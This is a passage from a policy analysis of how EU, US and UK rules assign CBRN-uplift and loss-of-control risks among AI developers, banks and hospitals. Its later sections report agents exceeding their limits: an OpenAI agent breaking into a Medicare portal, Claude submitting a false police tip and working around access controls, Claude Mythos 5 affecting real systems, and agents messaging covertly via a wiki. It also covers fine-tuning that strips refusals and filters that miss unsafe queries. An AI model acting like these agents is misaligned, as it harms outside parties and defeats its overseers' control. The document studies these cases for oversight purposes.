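People who compile catalogues can fairly answer much of this criticism, because they never meant a catalogue to replace the original texts. The Secure Controls Framework's table puts the full wording of GV-1.3-003 beside AAT-10, so anyone who reads that row sees the word "CBRN". The Secure Controls Framework's *SCF Overview & Practitioner Guidebook* (2025) strongly encourages readers to have a professional check their assumptions about compliance. Scarfone and colleagues say that users still need to read both documents when a crosswalk doesn't state how the linked items are related.

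This works for a compliance officer who starts from NIST's action and looks up the control, but less well for one who starts from AAT-10, collects whatever test records the company has and lets software fill in the rest. The second approach saves the labor, which is the main reason to use a catalogue. A matched control can then serve as one of the credentials Meyer and Rowan described.

An auditor can correct the error by asking for more than the control's text requires. How often this happens depends partly on auditors' instructions. The Secure Controls Framework's *Evidence Request List* is a standard guide to the records an assessor could reasonably expect to see. For companies seeking formal certification, the framework's *SCF Certification Assessment Guides* set out what an outside assessor will evaluate, how to score each control and what evidence a company needs. If the evidence required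 for AAT-10 were only "AI test plans and results", the drug company's bias tests would pass. An added line such as "including CBRN tests for models that can design molecules" would make them insufficient.

Such guides describe what assessors should request, which may differ from what they actually request. The request lists auditors sent to companies during real assessments would be better evidence, especially for companies that train or modify models. If those lists regularly included uplift tests, the loose match between GV-1.3-003 and AAT-10 would do little harm. The sample evidence in the Treasury-backed framework could influence auditors in finance in the same way.

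The requests could be simple. An auditor could ask the drug company for the CBRN test plan, the latest results and a record of what managers did about them. The auditor could ask the bank for the developer's uplift report and proof that it covers the chatbot version the bank now runs. Judging the quality of the science would take a specialist, but any auditor can compare the date on the drug company's plan with the date training began, or the version number in the developer's report with the one on the bank's server.

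## How regulators interpret the categories

A bank can give an auditor its AI developer's uplift report only if the developer wrote one. The law partly determines whether the developer had to write it, and can also determine who must be able to stop an AI agent. If a bank assumes that "the vendor handles it," legislators and regulators can assign the duty to a named party or leave no one responsible for the danger.

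### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained AI, such as the one behind a chatbot. A system is a product that uses a model, such as a tool for scoring loan applications. The company that develops either one and puts it on the market is its "provider", and a bank or hospital that uses a system in its work is a "deployer".

All providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including CBRN threats and loss of control. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, explain which companies count as providers. The Commission gained the power to fine providers a year after the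 duties took effect.

If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the company takes on those for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But if the developer has explicitly kept its model off the EU market, a company that puts the model into a European product takes over the developer's duties as well. A software firm that downloaded the model for free might not expect this.

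A hospital in Lyon that buys an ordinary chatbot has no duty to test it for CBRN uplift, because the developer must do that. For the hospital, the category is reassigned, since the law specifies who must do the work and what it involves, and gives a regulator the power to check it.

A hospital may not see the results of safety tests on the model it uses. Developers must tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits, but the detailed safety report under the EU's Code of Practice goes to the Commission's AI Office. A hospital that wants to know whether the tests covered its own version has to ask for this information in its contract.

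### When a modified model becomes a new one

Many deployers modify the models they buy, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A company that modifies a model enough becomes the provider of a new one and takes on a provider's duties.

Under the Commission's test, a company generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes this model on old discharge letters with 10²¹ operations is far below the threshold, so it generally would not become a provider.

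1. The threshold is a third of 6 × 10²⁵, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. The hospital used 10²¹, which is 20,000 times too little.
3. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the hospital's job in about a month. It would need almost 1,600 years to reach the threshold.

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. If the hospital can't find or estimate that amount, it uses a fixed threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. For models with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is a sixth of the true threshold in this example, but the hospital's compute would still be more than 3,000 times below the fixed one.

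The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when fine-tuning a model brings a provider's duties. Its *General FAQ* says the aim is to balance innovation and regulation, and that most fine-tuning should not meet the threshold. With a lower threshold, a clinic that fine-tuned a chatbot to use its letter format might have to run the same weapons tests as the company that built the model.

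The weakness of this test is that computation measures the size of a change but is a poor guide to its danger. Researchers have removed a model's trained refusals with very small amounts of fine-tuning. If the hospital did this so that its emergency doctors could ask about nerve agents, the new version might give far more CBRN uplift than the one the developer tested, even though the computation used would be far below the threshold.

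It is unclear whether the hospital could become a provider by another route. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines refer to a "significant change" in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which officials assess case by case. On that reading, the one-third threshold is only a presumption, and removing the refusals might count as a significant change because it raises systemic risk. The FAQ is stricter, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass that threshold.

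If the FAQ's interpretation is correct, nobody has a clear duty to test the hospital's version. Before release, the developer can reduce the problem by testing its model with the refusals removed, which is especially sensible for models that anyone can download and modify. The case is simpler when the developer itself loosens the filter at a hospital's request, because the developer is still the provider.

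### What European deployers must do

Deployers have their own duties under the Act when they use a "high-risk" system. The high-risk uses include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency patients and running safety components of water or electricity supplies. A deployer of such a system must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give trained people the authority to oversee the system
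- monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months
- stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities

These duties cover much of what a deployer can do about loss of control. But legislators chose the high-risk uses mainly for their effects on people's safety and rights, with little regard to how much an agent can do on its own. For example, a credit-scoring tool that only produces a number is high-risk, while an agent that pays a bank's suppliers generally is not, even though the agent could do much more damage if it ignored its instructions.

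For that agent, the bank must follow other laws, chiefly the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires banks to manage failures in their computer systems, whatever the cause. The part of the loss-of-control category that applies to deployers therefore stays separate for the listed uses but becomes part of general computer risk for all others.

A 2026 amendment also delayed the high-risk duties. The duties for the listed uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready. Civil society groups objected that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer. The delay also means that developers have duties on loss of control for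 more than two years before the Act's matching duties for deployers apply.

European financial supervisors have mostly fitted the Act into rules that banks and insurers already follow. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring, and found no significant contradictions. Banks can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion in August 2025 on AI that falls outside the high-risk group. Under the opinion, insurers are responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy, and should get the information they need from suppliers.

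An insurer could use that expectation to ask for uplift results, but it probably would not, because insurance supervisors usually ask about unfair prices, poor data and unexplained decisions.

### The California and New York laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

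| | EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
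| Duties on deployers | Separate duties for high-risk systems | None | None |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold but below both American ones. A bank in New York that bought it could not rely on either state law to make the developer publish anything.

Fine-tuning would not make a hospital a developer under SB 53 either, because a developer must itself have used, or plan to use, the required computation. The law has no equivalent of the one-third test. The two states therefore make a named party responsible for CBRN uplift from the largest models, but do not cover uplift from smaller models or modified versions.

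California's SB 53 only partly covers loss of control. If a frontier model escaped its operators' control and injured someone, the state would expect the developer to report it. But if the model was running a hospital's discharge system, the hospital would probably notice first, and SB 53 doesn't require it to tell the developer or the state. The hospital could still report the incident voluntarily, because California's emergency services office must also accept reports from the public.

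When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in 2024, he objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That is a good argument against rules based only on the model. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still covers companies based on computing power and revenue. A few large developers are much easier to supervise than every hospital in the state, and a transparency law need not do everything, but hospitals still need a separate rule for AI permissions and shutdown drills.

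New York is in a good position to connect oversight of AI developers with oversight of the financial firms that use their models. The amended RAISE Act places its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. If the AI office and the bank supervisors share information, the department could compare what a developer reports about a model with how a bank uses it.

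### American bank regulators step back

The closest thing American banks had to a rule on controlling AI was the 2011 guidance on model risk management from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Banks used it to validate and monitor models ranging from credit scores to fraud detectors. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026.

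OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new version of the guidance, confirms FINOS's statement that it excludes generative AI and agents. The agencies' one-line explanation is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticize a bank for failing to comply.

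These agencies' definition of a model would have excluded many AI tools anyway. It covers tools that turn data into "quantitative estimates", so a chatbot that produces text fits it poorly. It also excludes simple software that follows fixed rules.

Model risk management has always dealt with bad decisions based on faulty models, not with weapons or runaway agents, so the revision did not remove a catastrophic-risk category. But a bank would need the same practices of independent testing and continuous monitoring to notice an agent exceeding its authority. In April, the agencies excluded agents, and with them this part of loss of control, from the guidance without naming another document or party to deal with them. They did promise to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

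Commentators in American Banker disagreed about what the exclusion meant. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agents on their own. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* is more sympathetic to the regulators. It suggests that the technology was moving too fast for any fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. It also says that the old guidance was about the danger of using bad models, and that the new guidance also covers the danger of not using models at all.

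The speed of change in AI is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to offer no guidance, since some precautions don't depend on the technology. For example, a bank should know which AI agents can move money and be able to stop them, whatever model they use.

### What examiners did next

By June, bank regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. This reporting relies on unnamed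 sources, but it suggests that supervisors were discussing loss of control before much of their written guidance covered it.

State attorneys general wanted a firmer approach and asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepted that the agencies had stopped short of issuing rules but thought examiners already had some of the tools they needed (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

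State supervisors published their own playbook in September. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of the very largest banks, however, have national charters and are supervised by the OCC.

The OCC's examiner framework followed on November 4. It mainly addresses generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out, and it covers much of what a bank can do about loss of control. Examiners can look at what an agent is allowed to do and who is accountable for it. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring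 may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm but that an average performance score would hide.

The OCC ranks risk by consequences and by how much authority a bank gives the system. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April guidance gets this order wrong for this purpose, because its definition excludes most rules-based software, no matter how much money the software can move.

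The framework does not bind banks, however. They are not even expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Control over agents has returned as something examiners may ask about, but not as a duty on banks. It may still become a requirement in practice, because Morrison Foerster advises clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider, and a cautious bank will turn that into a checklist, much as Edelman would predict.

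The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, on the grounds that it adds to risks a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This works well for an AI agent that makes unauthorized payments, since banks have people, budgets and capital for operational failures. Banks have no equivalent for CBRN uplift. If a bank's chatbot helped a stranger make a nerve agent, the bank would have lost no money on a loan and its systems would have worked normally. Someone would have to classify the danger as a compliance or reputation risk, as Power's argument would predict.

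Morrison Foerster lists customer and financial impact among the factors for rating each use. Harm to outsiders would have to be counted under the broader factor of "decision consequence", and examiners could make sure it is by asking who else the use might harm.

### The wider British definition

By contrast, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, did not exclude generative AI or agents from its supervisory statement SS1/23, which it published in 2023 and which has applied since May 2024. Under SS1/23, a model can have qualitative outputs, so a chatbot that writes answers to customers could count as one.

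| | US agencies, April 2026 | OCC examiners, November 2026 | UK SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | Main subject | Included if they fit a broad definition of "model" |
| Banks | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets | National banks of all sizes | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Accountability inside the bank | Clear roles and responsibilities | Examiners may ask who is accountable | A named senior manager |
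| Force | No criticism for non-compliance | No expectations for banks | The supervisor expects banks to follow it |

The British regulator also expects banks to make sure that the models they buy meet the banks' own validation standards. That may be hard when a chatbot's developer reveals little about it. American critics of the old guidance could argue that this kind of rule doesn't fit generative AI. But at least a particular senior manager is responsible for the problem, and so has a personal reason to press the developer for answers or limit what the chatbot can do.

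SS1/23 helps much less with weapons. It defines model risk as harm from a model's errors or from misusing its outputs in business decisions. A chatbot that correctly explains how to make a toxin has made no error, and the person asking is not making a business decision for the bank. A broad definition of "model" therefore brings more AI under the bank's controls but doesn't cover every danger that AI poses.

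### What prosecutors will ask

On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) gave American companies outside banking some federal guidance by explaining how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. An official who helps lead the department's AI task force said companies should limit AI agents' authority, monitor the agents' effects in real time and welcome independent testing. The first two tasks fall to deployers as much as to developers.

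The DOJ memo adds no legal obligations and requires no particular test, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will instead ask what the company's AI is authorized to do, how the company tracks risks and how managers learn of incidents.

A company may get credit for a well-resourced program even if the program fails to prevent misconduct, a danger Meyer and Rowan would recognize. The department seems aware of it and warns in its memo that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't prove that a program works. If a hospital's agent approved its own medication orders, the hospital could not simply show prosecutors the setting that prohibited this, and a record of a shutdown drill would be much more useful.

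The memo does not change the allocation of catastrophic risks. It applies existing criminal law to everyone, so a deployer could face questions about an agent it failed to control, but prosecutors usually get involved after the harm has occurred.

### One new name for all AI

The Justice Department and OCC documents both refer to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because President Trump told federal agencies to use those terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He did so in an executive order signed on September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026).

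The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI, so the legal meaning did not change. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a spam filter counts as "Super Intelligence". The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), but only Congress can put one into law. Agencies have no deadline for switching to the new term and need not alter documents they have already issued (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026).

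Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's superintelligence rebrand, but inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that announces an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions.

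The best comparison is between the OCC's two guidance documents, which refer to "generative AI and agentic AI" in April and to generative and agentic SI in November. The November framework covers systems that the April bulletin left out, but the agencies had already said in April that they would return to the subject, so the new name doesn't explain the wider coverage. The order may have influenced the tone, since the OCC cites it when stating its support for the "reasonable adoption" of the technology. The OCC's own definition also includes the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", which would be hard for an examiner to assess.

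The order has made duties harder to find, though it has not moved any from one party to another. Dickey's *AI by any other name* describes this as a terminology problem for companies' governance programs. NIST's older documents still use "AI" and its newer ones use "SI", so software that builds crosswalks by matching words could treat two descriptions of the same danger as unrelated.

The new name also has an older meaning. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, and some of the gravest warnings about loss of control concern that kind of system. When a bank's risk committee reads about "SI control", the text may now be a rule for an invoice agent or a warning about machines that nobody could stop. The committee could dismiss the rule as science fiction, or assume that its invoice controls address the danger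 described in the warning.

Some officials are keeping the older usage. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near that very high level. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government uses. A national bank in San Francisco will therefore see its chatbot called AI in SB 53 and SI in the OCC's framework, so its staff will need to search for both terms.

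## What tests and incidents show

Staff who find every rule about their bank's chatbot, under either name, would still have to test its safeguards to know whether they work. Researchers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, ran a large test of content filters in 2025. There is less experimental evidence on loss of control, but in 2026 several AI agents acted outside their instructions on real computer systems.

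### A test of safety filters in finance

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to show that general lists of AI harms leave a "safety gap" in specialized fields. They first wrote their own list for investment firms, brokers and their technology vendors, drawing on existing AI taxonomies and on financial rules about handling information, communicating with clients and trading.

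The list has 14 categories. Some are specific to finance, such as "financial services impartiality", which covers advice on what to buy or sell, and "financial services misconduct", which includes inside information and market manipulation. Others, such as discrimination and personal data, also appear in general lists.

Illegal weapons fall under "social media headline risk", together with hate, drugs, suicide and criminal planning. The researchers define this category as content that may matter little to the business or its regulators but is likely to hurt a firm's reputation. At best, then, CBRN uplift is merged into a broader category and treated as a reputational risk, as Power's argument predicts. A question about buying a handgun and one about making a nerve agent would get the same label. The researchers say they spent little time on these subjects because earlier academic work covers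 them well.

The researchers then tested four free filters, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe: Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 from Meta, AEGIS from Nvidia and ShieldGemma from Google. The test queries came from four events where people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to get unsafe answers from financial question-answering systems. Reviewers judged 5,898 of the 10,400 queries unsafe. Each filter ran once with its own categories and once with the finance categories added to its instructions. The researchers measured false alarms with a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions.

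| Filter | Unsafe queries caught, own categories | Unsafe queries caught, finance categories added | False alarms, own categories | False alarms, finance categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

Even the best filter missed about 4,600 of the unsafe queries when it used its own categories. Adding the finance categories helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions, which would be too many for it to be usable in an office. Almost every version of the filters missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about a fund that tracks large US companies. The filters did no better on the systems' answers, catching at most 25% of the unsafe ones.

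Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had tied the filters to their original categories, so new instructions had little effect on what they detected. A bank that adds "weapons" to its filter's instructions should therefore test whether the filter detects anything new.

The filters also did poorly on subjects they were built for. Using their own categories, they caught between 23% and 46% of the headline-risk queries. This weakens the researchers' reason for treating the subject briefly, because a filter in a financial product can handle a topic badly even when academic work covers it well.

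But these figures are weak evidence about CBRN uplift, because the researchers give no separate figure for weapons. Headline risk is a broad category, and one of the missed queries only suggested that the Indian government was corrupt. The filters usually caught queries similar to those they were originally trained on, such as queries about crime and violence, so they might have caught every plain request for a nerve agent recipe.

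### What the finance test leaves open

The test is good evidence that general filters miss harms specific to finance. It doesn't show that a finance list could replace a general one, and Gehrmann and colleagues don't argue that it could. They call general frameworks valuable starting points and consider existing filters useful for the categories those filters officially cover. They didn't build a finance-specific filter. To test whether one could replace a general filter, someone would have to run both on questions about market abuse and CBRN, and compare what each missed.

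Bloomberg's list covers only risks visible in text, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a server to get a sensible answer. The filters tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Bloomberg also sells AI tools to financial firms, though it published detailed results for each filter and category.

False alarms are a practical reason for a bank not to run its own weapons filter. Gehrmann and colleagues imagine a filter that wrongly flags 1% of safe queries when only 0.01% of queries are malicious:

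1. Out of a million queries, 100 are malicious.
2. The filter flags about 10,000 safe ones by mistake.
3. Even if it catches every malicious query, staff see 100 false alarms for each real one.

Requests for help with a nerve agent must be far rarer. If a bank received one in every ten million queries (an invented figure), a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about 20,000 false alarms for each real request. The developer would face the same ratio, but it can employ people who would recognize the real request and can look for patterns across many customers. This supports leaving most of the detection to the developer. The bank still has to decide what happens after an alarm. The researchers suggest suspending the user's access or having a person review the case.

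### Whether adapted models keep their safeguards

A deployer can weaken a model's refusals without intending to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained two models a little further on ordinary, harmless examples, and both became more likely to answer prohibited requests. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models adapted for medicine and found that they complied with harmful requests more readily than general models with safety training. Some of the medical models were built on versions without that training, so the medical adaptation may not explain the difference.

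Both studies tested models that are now old, and both mixed many kinds of harmful request, so they can't show how a current hospital chatbot would respond to a CBRN request. They do give deployers a reason to check whether fine-tuning has changed a model's safety behavior. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on discharge letters, for example, could rerun the developer's safety questions afterward and compare the answers.

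Many developers also run a separate classifier that checks messages to and from the model. Fine-tuning the model doesn't alter this filter, but the filter can fail too. According to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. A contract that requires the developer to report such failures doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed them. The hospital might find such a gap sooner by running a few harmless test questions from the developer every month.

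### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament.

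OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to OpenAI's delay of nearly three months.

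The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or kept its access. But this was OpenAI's account of its own model, and the agency received it 83 days after the event.

The case probably fits the federal definition of a control incident, since the agent took a significant action that nobody had told it to take. FINOS uses "misalignment" to mean answers that stray from their purpose. A check for that might have missed the case, because a report on medical spending could be accurate and on topic even if it was based on stolen data.

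### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model used the form to claim it remembered someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

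Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found that their system had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. By luck, the spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time or causing something worse.

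Whether this was a control incident depends on how one reads the instructions. A false statement about a murder could easily count as "destructive", in which case the model broke a rule. On a narrower reading, Anthropic wrote a poor rule and the model stayed within it. A hospital could make the same mistake by telling an agent never to delete records but forgetting to forbid adding false ones.

The police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or an access token requirement to reach data, or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Anthropic described the effects as minimal and attributed most of the behavior to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't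 explain the tip, since nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

### Which controls would have helped

In one incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on the incident in August and no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

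| Incident | Control for whoever ran the agent | Control for the organization affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Limits on outside connections, and live alerts when an agent probes a server | Security testing of public websites, and quick handling of reported flaws |
| Police tip | A person's approval before the agent submits a form on a live website | Checking a tip before acting on it |
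| UK cyber test | No internet access unless the exercise needs it | Ordinary defenses against intruders |

Sector frameworks already contain several controls like those in the middle column, such as the ones FINOS lists for agents that exceed their authority. A bank or hospital running one of these agents would have had good reason to use those controls. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, so they were responsible for deployment as well as development.

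Services Australia neither developed nor deployed the OpenAI agent that affected it, and the Philadelphia police had not chosen to use Claude, so guidance on selecting and supervising AI tools would not have helped them. General cybersecurity and ordinary police work protected them, which supports the heavy emphasis on attackers in many sector documents. A website's defenses should work the same way whether the intruder is a criminal or a badly supervised agent.

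In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned businesses, infrastructure operators and government bodies about such agents. The warning followed a test of OpenAI models' hacking ability, during which the models accessed Hugging Face, an online library for AI researchers. The Medicare breach had happened by then, but Services Australia didn't know about it.

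Affected organizations also need prompt notice, and existing laws may not require it. Neither the Medicare breach nor the police tip injured anyone, so California's incident-reporting duty probably didn't apply. A sector regulator can require a hospital to report an intrusion by its own agent, but the regulator may have no power over a foreign developer whose agent breaks into the hospital.

### How companies find these incidents

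In both the Medicare and police cases, the developer found the problem by searching old records, but such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January and was not found until August.

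Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. Few hospitals could search on that scale, and many may not keep complete records of what their agents do. Most known cases come from developers, but this is weak evidence that agents behave better at banks and hospitals, because developers have more records, more staff to read them and, after a public scandal, more reason to publish what they find. Even with these advantages, OpenAI took a week to notice that one of its agents was hacking a company, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

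The cases can't establish a general failure rate either. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while nine in 43 is about one in five. Claude probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system in most of the 481 million transcripts, whereas the British test combined a hacking task with an open connection. A bank's invoice agent is in a different situation from both, so the bank would learn more by counting how often its own agent attempts something outside its permissions.

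### How much the incidents say about catastrophe

These cases involve loss of control only in the limited sense that agents exceeded their authority. In the four cases it examined in September, Anthropic found that Claude never abandoned the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence. It also found that Claude sometimes tried to stop the task. No agent in the cases described here is known to have resisted shutdown or copied itself to escape its operator. The direct harm from these cases was far below any threshold for catastrophe, and they provide no evidence about CBRN uplift.

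These cases are still more than ordinary software errors. When Anthropic changed one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behavior. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI agents also used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. A utility that monitored each agent separately could miss such communication.

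Anthropic judged that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

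The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. After reading examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. A bank that relies on a developer's public report would not see such examples, even though they might change its decision.

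Why the risk is low matters to anyone adapting a framework. If safeguards were the main protection, a power company could ask whether they also covered its own version of the model. But if the main protection is that models have limited ability, that protection weakens as models improve, even if the company changes nothing else. A company that left loss of control out of its policy in July because the risk was low would have to reconsider with each new model.

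With much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as less likely when customers use its models than when Anthropic uses them internally. This assessment supports placing the main duty for catastrophic loss of control on developers, though it comes from the company that sells the models. A hospital would still need to control an agent that could approve the wrong medication, because the mistake could kill a patient even if it wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

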